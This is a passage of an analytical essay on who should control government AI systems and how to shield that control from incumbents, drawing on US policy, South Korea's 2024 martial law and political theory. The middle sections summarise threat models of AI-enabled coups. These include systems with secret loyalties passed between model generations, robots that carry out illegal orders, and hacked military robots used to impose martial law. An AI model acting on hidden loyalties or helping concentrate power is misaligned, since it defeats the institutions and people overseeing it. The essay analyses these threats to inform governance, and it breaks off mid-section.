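# Insulating Control of State AI Systems from Elected Incumbents

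## State AI systems, who controls them, and what insulation means

A state AI system is an AI system that a government uses to decide, advise or act in carrying out its own functions, whoever built it. One such system might search every citizen's tax returns, benefit claims, border crossings and court files at once. Without AI, that search would require thousands of clerks and the cooperation of several departments, which provides some protection against misuse. With AI, it requires approval and some computer time. Someone must have the authority to approve it, such as the head of an agency, the president or prime minister, a judge, or a board whose members no politician can easily dismiss.

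Who controls a state AI system matters most when the person who wants it to run a search also has elections to win. An incumbent, meaning the elected leader or party now holding executive office, may want the system to find tax cheats and also damaging information about a rival. Some people would therefore give control of state AI to bodies that the incumbent cannot pressure. Others would leave it with elected leaders, because voters can at least remove them, and a third camp would split it among several holders. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of "control" each side means.

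### What there is to control

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker's permission and can retrain it, for instance to stop it refusing certain requests. Running a model also requires computing power, which comes from specialized chips in data centers. It takes little computing power to read one person's records but a great deal to read a whole population's, so whoever allocates the chips can slow or prevent a mass search without access to the model.

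Developers write a document describing how the model should behave, often called a specification or a constitution, and train the model on it. The agency that deploys the model then adds its own instructions. The agency can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon, but changing the trained behavior takes a training run and technical staff, who will know about the change.

Access credentials are the passwords and digital keys that determine who can give the model tasks and which databases it can open. They are probably the most practical control for the records search, since a model without a key to the tax database cannot read tax returns, however capable it is. Approval of new uses is a separate matter. If an agency bought a model to summarize letters from the public, someone has to decide whether it may also rank the letter writers for investigation. The new use may require no change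 to the software, so a check of the software alone would miss it.

Activity logs record what users asked and what the system did. They are useful only to people who can read them, and only if nobody with a motive to delete them is able to. Several parties can also shut off the system. A vendor can revoke a license, a cloud company can close an account, and an agency can cancel its own credentials.

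An office that holds some of these levers may still control very little. Suppose a board must approve every new use of one particular model, but the agency can install a second model on its own chips. The board's approval power then constrains the agency only to the extent that the law stops it from using the second model to avoid review.

### Command, veto, rules and inspection

A body can hold any of four powers over each of these levers. Command power lets it make a system act. Veto power lets it stop a system or refuse its use, but not make it act. Rule-setting power lets it decide in advance which uses are allowed and on what conditions, but not rule on each case. Inspection power lets it read logs, demand documents and question staff, but not decide what happens next.

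In the records search example, the holder of command power orders the search, and the holder of a veto has to countersign the order. The rule-setter may have written a year earlier that every search must name a suspect. The inspector finds out in March that the agency ran 40,000 searches in January without naming one.

The powers to command, veto and inspect carry different risks, and arguments about insulation often go wrong by treating them as one. An unelected board with command over police AI would itself be a new center of force. If the board had only a veto, the worst it could do is block things, including things the public needs. An inspector could do even less harm, but also less good. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, shows the limits of inspection alone. In a review of AI inventories at 23 civilian agencies, GAO made 35 recommendations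 to 19 agencies, including that 15 agencies fix missing or faulty entries, but it had no power to make any of them comply.

### What insulation is made of

Insulation means rules that limit an incumbent's power to direct, replace, defund or bypass a public body. Legislators have been building such bodies for a long time, mostly to run central banks, elections, audits and public broadcasting, and the tools are fairly standard:

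- Fixed terms, ideally longer than the incumbent's own, and staggered so that no single leader fills the whole board at once.
- For-cause removal, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect or misconduct. American courts have lately cut this protection back sharply.
- Shared appointment, in which one institution nominates and another confirms.
- A budget that does not depend on the incumbent's yearly goodwill.
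- A legal mandate of the body's own, so that its duties come from statute and not from an order the incumbent can withdraw.

The Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, formally has the full set of protections. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them to 14-year terms that expire two years apart. The statute permits their removal only "for cause", and the Board is funded from the bank's earnings instead of annual votes of Congress. Yet the Board publishes a list of its AI uses under a memorandum from the president's budget office, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. A body can have strong protection when setting interest rates and still follow the executive's rules on paperwork, so it makes sense to ask which decisions its insulation covers.

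Each tool addresses a different threat. Terms and removal rules make it harder to replace people, a separate budget makes it harder to cut off their funding, and a statutory mandate limits orders from above. Bypass is harder to prevent with AI. A president who dislikes the central bank's interest rate cannot simply set up a rival currency, but an agency that dislikes a board's refusal may be able to buy another model within weeks. To prevent this, the mandate would have to cover the task, whatever system performs it.

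All the tools listed above concern formal independence, the protection a body has on paper. Actual independence is how far the body decides without following the incumbent's wishes in practice, and a body can have one without the other. A board with ten-year terms may approve every search because its members hope for a better post afterward. A career official whom the minister could dismiss tomorrow may refuse a search and keep the job because dismissal would cause a scandal. Formal independence is easy to measure by reading the statute, but a board's actual independence from a government shows only when the two disagree. If they have agreed for years, the government may have behaved well, or the board may have been too timid to object.

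A body that controls the state's own AI is also different from a regulator of AI companies, though public debate conflates the two. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have a federal office license outside auditors for the companies that build the most advanced models. Transformer described the bill as the most serious yet in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such auditors could find a model safe to sell without settling whether the police may run it on everyone's tax returns.

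### Who holds the levers in the United States

Executive branch officials who answer to the president hold nearly all of the US government's means of controlling state AI systems. Private companies hold most of the other means of control.

The best public record of civilian AI uses is the inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) posted on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number already deployed or in pilot at 1,818. Press reports of the growth over the previous year range from 70% to 105%, apparently because they use different versions of the earlier count. Some of the growth reflects changes in what agencies report. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly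 because it began to list research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

OMB sets the rules, but agencies apply them to themselves. An agency must label a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for certain consequential decisions, and must then follow minimum risk practices or stop the use. Agencies put that label on 445 uses, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. In another 110 cases, FedScoop reported, agencies started from a presumption of high impact and then decided that the label did not apply. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who studied the inventory, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Under that test, an agency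 that used AI to search everyone's records and passed a list of names to human investigators could argue that the investigators, not the search, were the basis for whatever followed.

Some civilian systems already check that the bureaucracy follows the president. At the Administration for Children and Families, two tools look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with presidential orders against diversity programs. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI more widely to keep the work of government "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". An elected president may properly want officials to carry out policy, but such tools also let the center easily spot departures from its wishes that it would once have missed.

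Military and intelligence uses are not in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, and the published figures also leave out the intelligence agencies. The main public document on these uses is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It keeps responsibility for AI with commanders and agency heads. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that personnel depend on. Agencies are to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy. If an agency head grants an exception, the report goes to two White House assistants, and the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. A classified annex was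 due within 90 days.

That clause makes sense only because the government does not own what it uses. Private firms built both the models and the computing power on which the security agencies rely, as Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), points out in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. For a while this gave vendors something like a veto, which Anthropic tried to use when it refused to let the Pentagon drop two limits from its contract. The veto was weak because other suppliers were available. In spring 2026 Google agreed to classified use of its models for "any lawful governmental purpose", the terms OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The June memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors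 quickly. That protects the military from dependence on one company, but it also means that a single company's refusal will do little to limit how the government uses AI.

It is less settled who decides what "lawful" means. Nguyen argues that the memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance but does not specify whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful. In practice the executive decides first, because it knows about the use before anyone else does, and it mostly follows rules it wrote itself. Autonomous weapons come under a Pentagon directive that the department could rescind at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, as the research group Forethought points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Contracts also often bar the company from retaining data, so it may have no log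 of what its model did.

Three days before the memorandum, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The Director of the NSA, who serves at the president's pleasure, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. The order rules out any mandatory license. Early access is much less than control, since the weights stay with the company unless it agrees otherwise. But it lets parts of the executive learn what a new model can do before most outsiders, and the order gives Congress and the courts no equivalent. The administration finalized the details in August but had not published them by 10 September,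 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

Since then the military side has moved furthest. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Combatant commands take their orders from the president through the defense secretary, so the plan would add to command power within the existing chain.

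Congress controls the budget, can inspect through its auditor and committees, and can write binding rules. In June, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for domestic spying or for launching nuclear weapons, and she hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, Transformer reported. Such a statute would bind a later president, who could replace a memorandum, as Trump did in June when he replaced one from the Biden years.

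### Britain and China

In a parliamentary state the incumbent usually controls the legislature too, because the government is whoever commands a majority there. Britain therefore relies more on other checks. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to hold and examine a bulk personal dataset, meaning records mostly about people of no intelligence interest, generally needs a minister's warrant and then the approval of a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office. The commissioner can veto something very close to a search of everyone's records but cannot order one. The Act regulates the data and contains little about the AI that might read it.

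China has no elected national incumbent from whom control of AI systems could be insulated. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic could take its dispute with the Pentagon to court, but a Chinese AI company that refused to cooperate with the security services would face courts that the Party also leads.

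## The case for insulating control from elected leaders

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes declined. AI could take that need away, and the case for insulation rests on this possibility. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. An incumbent who wants to arrest rivals, search everyone's records or shut down a parliament needs many soldiers, police and officials to do the work.
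2. Some of them will refuse, stall or leak. A leader who expects this will never give some of the orders.
3. AI systems that obey whoever commands them could do so much of the work that the leader no longer needs most of those people.
4. Elections do not make up for the loss, because a leader can act before the next election or use the same systems to tilt it.
5. Therefore someone whom the incumbent cannot direct, replace, defund or bypass must hold some of the power over state AI systems.

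Supporters of insulation often add that this someone should be an independent agency, a separate claim that nothing in the list establishes.

In a large government, the second step involves friction. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limit on US presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. No president can follow what nearly 3 million employees are doing, and career officials can slow down or misread an instruction they dislike. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

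### Coups that need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how machines could replace people in a seizure of power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would get around that loyalty by using AI to do what once needed many willing people. This would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

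One way to get there is singular loyalty, where the AI systems that do an institution's work answer to one person or a small group. Davidson and his colleagues do not expect this by default, since many people will press for military and government AI that follows the law. But a head of state has authority over the army and can push for systems that obey, especially in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a military under threat from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Deciding this is hard in any case, because in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal.

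Secret loyalty is harder to detect, because the system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company, who could replace staff with obedient AI workers and have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor until a military bought a model that had it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect.

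The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. In another scenario, a president keeps the best hacking tools for a small group of officials. When the legislature opposes the president, these officials hack the army's robots, disable some and use the others to impose martial law.

Of the dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, only singular loyalty comes mainly from elected leaders. If a company executive had hidden a loyalty in a system, a board that the president cannot dismiss would be no better than a ministry at finding it, unless the board also had access to the training data and the inside of the model. Generals and executives could hold exclusive access as easily as presidents could, and firm control by the elected leader helps protect against a coup by generals. The paper's analysis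 therefore gives reason to worry about everyone who is close to controlling these systems, and the case it makes for insulation is rather narrower than a quick reading would suggest.

In April 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" argued that all these dangers depended on AI much more advanced than any available at the time. The dangers from singular and secret loyalties also depended on governments and armies deploying such AI in their key institutions. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the most dramatic scenarios still depend on robots that can replace soldiers.

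### Presidential control with existing tools

Rozenshtein's concern needs less from the technology. He describes five mechanisms by which AI would concentrate power in the White House, and says that all of them are possible with today's tools or those of the next few years. Four of them widen what a president can do:

- Emergency powers. Adversaries armed with AI could attack power grids and banks so often that emergencies never end, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. A president might switch on mass monitoring for a two-day crisis and never switch it off.
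- Perfect enforcement. Agencies have never had the staff to pursue every violation, so they choose. Software that found every visa overstay and started a case against each person would make mercy optional. It would also make the law harsher than Congress meant, because Congress set penalties in the expectation that officials would ignore most minor violations.
- Information dominance. US courts do not apply the First Amendment to the government's own speech, and AI would let the White House send every voter a different message at almost no cost.
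- The national security "black box". Secrecy surrounds military AI that even its designers cannot fully explain, and an operation may be over in minutes, before Congress hears of it.

The fifth mechanism is control over the executive branch, through what Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Staff would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders, signing statements and social media posts to predict what the president wants. Agencies would then use the model to check each memo against the president's priorities, screen meeting agendas and compare every recommendation with the president's predicted view.

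After that, the model would start to supply opinions the president never had. Rozenshtein reckons that even the most studious presidents can attend to only 20 or 30 big issues and must leave the rest to others. The proxy could infer a position on a wetlands permit or the labeling of organic food from what the president has said about energy or farming. To keep it accurate, staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where it was wrong.

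This is the easiest of the five to build, since it mostly involves reading text and comparing it with other text. Part of it already exists. The grant-screening tools at the Administration for Children and Families do a narrow version of the same check. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Meta also had no way to veto this use, because Llama's weights are public.

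Rozenshtein's claim about today's tools is weaker for the other mechanisms. Software can match visa records and draft notices, but officers still have to make the arrests. Information dominance, as he imagines it, includes social media companies agreeing to bury news of congressional hearings, and they could refuse. A cyber counterattack that finishes in three minutes requires officials to have delegated the authority beforehand, which they can decline to do. Emergency powers are mostly a matter of law, and AI provides the occasion for using them.

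The claim that leaders could tilt elections has the least evidence behind it. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a head of state with sole use of superhuman AI wins landslides through perfectly targeted messages, but the scenario is only an illustration and includes no data on how much such messages would sway real voters. Selective enforcement seems the more likely danger. Governments hold many legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use them selectively against opponents. The case for insulation would hold even if leaders could not tilt elections, because they could still misuse state AI systems between them.

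### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was such a leader. He declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, after a long deadlock with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so he had to keep legislators from voting.

According to the Constitutional Court's ruling in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon had the defense minister send troops to the Assembly and told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the door and pull out the people inside. He phoned the national police commissioner six times. The commissioner closed off the building, and some members climbed over fences to get in. The defense minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate the Speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest, and Yoon phoned the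 deputy head of the National Intelligence Service to get that agency's help. Yoon also sent troops to inspect the National Election Commission's computers.

Many of the people who received these orders did not carry them out. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly tell him the purpose of the flight. At the counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The deputy intelligence chief did not help with the arrests. The command's arrest teams put on stab-proof vests and then spent the night at highway rest stops and toll booths, according to Bizhankook. The Assembly voted to end martial law at 01:02.

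Some of the best-known refusals look less clear now. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said he received the order to drag lawmakers out but did not pass it on, according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024). One of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak did pass it on, shortly before 1 a.m., and suggested cutting the electricity if necessary (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Colonel Cho Sung-hyun won a medal in 2025 for keeping his troops from crossing the bridge to the Assembly, but a special prosecutor indicted him for insurrection in August 2026. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that investigators had evidence he first told his men to go in with batons and remove people, and reversed this only at around 1 a.m. His lawyers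 say he thought it was a counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held back, and an earlier special prosecutor had declined to charge him.

A leader who needs people's cooperation can sometimes get it. Many people obeyed when Yoon declared martial law in South Korea. The police sealed the Assembly, and military intelligence agents entered the election commission. Two months earlier, the armed forces had flown drones over Pyongyang. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported that an appeal court sentenced him on 4 December 2026 to 23 years on charges that he ordered the flights to create a pretext for martial law. In 1980, South Korean paratroopers also obeyed orders to crush the uprising in Gwangju and killed many civilians.

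Even so, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively. Obedient machines might have removed some of these obstacles.

The helicopter clearance would have been the easiest step to automate. Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the troops by 42 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Commend 11 Service Members*. Won puts their arrival at 23:40. Software that approved any flight with a valid military code would have got them to the Assembly at about 22:58, with two hours to stop the vote instead of 80 minutes. Ordinary automation could do that without advanced AI. Finding the politicians would also have been easy for a system with access to phone locations, if the person giving the order had the credentials. Replacing the lawyers is a less certain case, because a language model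 might well have produced the same objection to the search, though the commander could have asked a different model.

Dragging lawmakers out past a crowd would have required soldiers or robots that could replace them. With today's machines, Yoon's operation would have been faster and better informed, but it would still have needed people at the door. No one knows whether 42 more minutes would have been enough.

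The threat of punishment would also not have deterred obedient machines. Kwak said he knew that whoever carried out the order would later face legal responsibility. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment, his defense minister to 30 years, the police commissioner to 12 and the head of the Assembly's guards to three, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. An appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027. The prospect of prison makes subordinates hesitate even when they have no strong views about democracy. A leader who relies on AI still risks prison but no longer has to persuade hundreds of others to take the same risk.

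### Why a leader would accept limits

Incumbents would have to create these limits, or at least accept them. Rozenshtein doubts that American presidents will, since they can veto restrictions on their own power and both parties like that power when they hold it. Yet politicians have set up independent courts, central banks and regulators many times. The usual explanations are time inconsistency, credible delegation and insurance against losing office.

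Time inconsistency, an idea from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), means that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government's goals have not changed. Flood relief is an example from the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, shown here with invented numbers. Ten families could build beside a river that is sure to flood. Each gains 3 from the location and loses 8 in the flood, unless the government spends 6 on relief to prevent the loss. A family that expects no relief builds elsewhere, because building by the river would leave it 5 worse off.

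The government therefore announces that it will pay no relief. But once ten houses are standing, relief costs 60 and prevents losses of 80, so a government that cares about its citizens pays. The families know this, so they build. They gain 30 and the relief costs 60, which leaves society 30 worse off than if everyone had believed the announcement, even though nobody was greedy or foolish. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprise in Kydland and Prescott's result was that the problem arises even when all households are alike.

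*Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (Majone 1996) uses the same reasoning to explain why democracies need bodies that do not answer to voters. A regulator with a long term and a narrow task lacks some of the reasons that a politician facing an election has to break a promise. A politician who hands the decision to such a regulator gives up some power in exchange for a promise that people believe. Central banks are the standard example, and a later section examines how well that example supports the argument.

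For AI, this motive is strong only where the government needs people's trust. Suppose a tax agency promises that its AI will read returns only to check taxes. Once people have filed honestly, the government will be tempted to search the same returns for illegal immigrants or for the opposition's donors. People who foresee this will hide income, so a government that wants their taxes gains from giving an outsider a veto over new uses of the returns. The same is true of health records and businesses' confidential data.

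A police force that already has the cameras gains much less from being trusted, and an army hardly needs its opponents' trust at all. Surveillance also differs from central banking because investors who distrust a government can raise its borrowing costs within days, while people under surveillance often cannot respond or do not know they should. A government loses less by breaking its word to people as AI gets better at working without their cooperation.

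Insurance against losing office looks more promising. The political scientist Terry Moe argued around 1990 that parties in power shield American agencies from political control, including their own, because they know their opponents will one day be in charge. In 2003, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument about constitutional courts, that people drafting a constitution give judges more power when they cannot tell who will win the coming elections. One of his cases was South Korea, whose main parties agreed on a constitutional court in 1987 without knowing who would win the presidency. In 2025, that court unanimously removed President Yoon from office.

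Both parties have good reason to fear state AI in the other's hands, which should give them a motive to insulate it. But the incumbents who could do the most harm with AI have the least reason to insulate it, because controlling it can make them less likely to lose power. Suppose an incumbent party would lose 2 if its opponents took over uninsulated systems, and would gain 1 from using them freely if it stayed in power. With a 40% chance of defeat, insulation prevents an expected loss of 0.8 and forgoes an expected gain of 0.6, so the party benefits from it. If control of the systems cuts the chance of defeat to 25%, the prevented loss falls to 0.5 and the forgone gain rises to 0.75, so the party is better off without insulation.

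If that is right, politicians are most likely to agree to insulation before anyone knows who will benefit from the systems. Davidson and his colleagues make roughly this point when they say that even powerful leaders should want protections from behind a "veil of ignorance". Insurance can also produce a bad agency, because a party that expects defeat may fill a protected board with its friends and claim that the board is independent.

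### Why an agency?

None of this shows that the check should be an independent agency. The South Korean evidence, if anything, favors other kinds of check. A colonel in charge of airspace, a group of military lawyers, the crowd outside the National Assembly and the elected legislators inside all obstructed Yoon on the night he declared martial law. Insulated judges acted against him afterwards, but they had months to do it.

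The National Election Commission, which Yoon targeted that night, is independent under the constitution but could not protect itself. Soldiers entered its building, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. The Korea Times (2024) reported that a lawmaker credited the soldiers' passive resistance for their removing nothing, including the servers, and that some had delayed carrying out their orders by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. The commission's independence therefore survived partly because the soldiers sent to violate it were slow to obey.

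Fixed terms and for-cause removal protect a board in charge of state AI only if someone enforces them. If obedient machines replace the guards, clerks and technicians who would enforce them, the board's legal right to refuse would do little unless its refusal physically stopped the system. The board would need to hold the access keys or control the chips for every model the president's staff might use.

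An agency can keep people on duty at 22:46 on a Tuesday, when Colonel Kim got his first request, and can hire staff with the clearances and skills to read a classified system's logs. Courts mostly wait for someone to sue, and few people sue over a program they have never heard of. In parliamentary states such as Britain, a vote like the one in Seoul would be much less likely. These are stronger reasons to want a standing body that can refuse requests quickly than to give that body command. Giving command to a single board also means that a leader has only one body to capture.

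Davidson and his colleagues mostly want to spread control among several holders and to train AI systems to follow the law. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, along with more technical expertise in Congress and the courts, and warns that the agencies it oversees might capture the inspector. South Korea's own response has been to work on the people who receive the orders. Its defense ministry wants to change the law that requires soldiers to obey, so that they may challenge clearly unlawful orders, according to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*

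## The case for keeping control with elected leaders

The reluctance that slowed Yoon's soldiers also slows lawful orders. A party can win an election on a promise to change asylum rules and find years later that officials have done little to carry it out. People who want elected leaders to control state AI start from cases like this. Voters chose the leader and can remove them, but they can't choose or remove the official, board member or company executive who might decide instead.

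In December 2025, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out to Rozenshtein that the president, unlike the bureaucracy, is elected. He asked why firmer presidential control should be called dictatorship if AI stays within the law. Rozenshtein told him to imagine the other party's president with the same power.

### One person to blame

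Alexander Hamilton made the classic version of this argument in 1788, in the Federalist essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Most states then had a governor who could act only with a council's consent. In Federalist 70, Hamilton argued that one person can act quickly and in secret. He called this quality energy and thought it essential to defending the country and enforcing its laws. He added that a single executive lets voters see whom to blame. When several people share a decision, each can blame another, so a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice Roberts quoted that line in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

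Hamilton also objected to councils that could only withhold consent. A board that had to countersign every search of the whole population's records would be such a council. If a search ruined innocent people, the president could point to the board's approval. If the board refused a search and an attack followed, the president could blame the board, whose members voters could not dismiss.

In Federalist 72, Hamilton extended the argument to the officials who run departments, writing that they should count as the president's assistants or deputies and work under the president's supervision. In 1789, the first Congress debated whether the president could dismiss a department head without the Senate's agreement. James Madison said that only this power could preserve "the chain of dependence" between officials and voters, with every grade of officer depending on the president and the president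 on the community. The Supreme Court relied on both men in June 2026 when it upheld President Trump's dismissal of a trade commissioner.

Both men allowed for other arrangements. Hamilton thought slow deliberation usually helps a legislature, so his argument leaves Congress free to set rules for state AI in advance. Madison said in the same summer of 1789 that the comptroller of the Treasury, who settled public accounts, should not serve purely at the president's pleasure, because the job was partly judicial. An official who audits the activity logs of a state AI system looks more like that comptroller than like a secretary of state.

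Rozenshtein's presidential proxy would make Madison's chain much stronger, but AI could also weaken its top link. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to consult their own model, which would gather information from across the government. Most current limits on federal AI use come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution requires presidents to keep exercising independent judgment. If a president approved whatever the model recommended, voters would still know whom to blame, but the person they elected would no longer be deciding.

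### Kagan on presidential direction

Elena Kagan made the best-known modern version of the argument in "Presidential Administration" (2001), nine years before she joined the Supreme Court. She had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, where the president issued public directives to agencies and presented the results as his own. In 1999, for example, he directed the labor secretary to propose a rule letting states pay unemployment benefits to new parents on leave.

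Kagan thought presidential direction made agencies more responsive. Without it, an agency may follow its own habits or listen mostly to the industries and interest groups it deals with every day. A president answers to a national electorate and so has more reason to care what the general public wants. Presidential direction also gives citizens a familiar person to hold responsible for rules that few could otherwise trace to anyone, and it can speed up a slow agency.

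Kagan's argument has limits. Clinton's directives were public, so voters could judge them, but a president could control an agency by changing its model's hidden instructions without voters knowing. Kagan also thought Congress could make agencies independent if it chose, and as a justice she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

She also made an exception for individual cases that agencies decide on a formal record, where she thought presidential involvement was improper. That exception could matter a great deal for AI. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that decisions about individual cases, most of them informal, make up perhaps 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. He said it would be easy to build a model that scores every asylum application and tune it to any president's wishes. Many such decisions are too informal to fall clearly within Kagan's exception, but the reason for it still applies,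 because an applicant's case should depend on the facts and the law.

### Dahl against guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against the alternative, guardianship, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is rule by people chosen for knowledge or virtue who do not answer to voters, an idea that goes back to Plato. Nuclear weapons seemed to be the best modern case for it because the subject was technical, much of it was secret, and a mistake could kill millions.

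Dahl replied that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also need to know which ends are right and be willing to pursue them even against their own interests. A physicist can say what a warhead does to a city, but a physicist's training doesn't show whether a government may threaten to destroy a city to prevent a war. Dahl saw no body of moral knowledge that experts had mastered and ordinary citizens had not.

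The same difficulty arises with risk, even when everyone agrees on the aim. Suppose engineers estimate that a search of everyone's records would find 200 serious tax frauds and wrongly flag 5,000 people. Their skill improves the estimate, but it gives them no special standing to decide whether catching 200 frauds justifies 5,000 false accusations. In nuclear strategy, even the estimates were unreliable, because no one had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

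Dahl accepted that citizens can delegate decisions to experts, as a patient does to a surgeon, provided they keep the ability to take those decisions back. He complained that Americans had lost that ability, or had never had it, because a small group around the president made the nuclear decisions with little public control. His argument is therefore hard to use in support of leaving state AI to the president.

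Dahl instead proposed that citizens chosen by lot study a difficult issue with experts' help and advise elected officials on it. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he imagined about a thousand people spending perhaps a year on one issue. Such a panel could help a legislature decide whether the police may ever search the whole population's records, but it would be too slow to help an officer who needed an answer the same night.

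Dahl's argument is strongest against letting experts command a system or set its rules, since both involve moral choices. It is much weaker against letting them inspect one, because experts are the right people to answer technical questions such as whether someone deleted a week of activity logs.

### War and a slow bureaucracy

Hamilton's point about energy is most persuasive in war. Commanders need to know that a system will do what they order, and two authorities with power over the same weapon could give it conflicting instructions. A board could also be too slow to respond, since an attack on a power grid may be over before its members can meet.

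That is a good reason to keep command in a single chain and not to require outside approval during an operation. It is a much weaker reason to oppose rules made beforehand. A law that bars a system from choosing human targets causes no delay once a battle has begun, though commanders may object that nobody can foresee every case.

The complaint about bureaucracy is old. Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt both fought to control their officials, as Goldsmith pointed out, and presidents since Roosevelt have continued to move decisions into the White House. An official who quietly stalls a lawful policy is using a power that no statute granted. AI could remove that power, and supporters of presidential control say this would benefit the people who voted for the policy.

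A tool that gets lawful orders past reluctant officials will also get unlawful orders past them, unless something distinguishes the two. Goldsmith assumed that the AI would follow the law. Rozenshtein answered that the argument relied heavily on this assumption, and that nobody was sure how to build a law-following AI or whether Congress would require one.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

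In 2026 a court heard these arguments in a dispute over two limits in a contract. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

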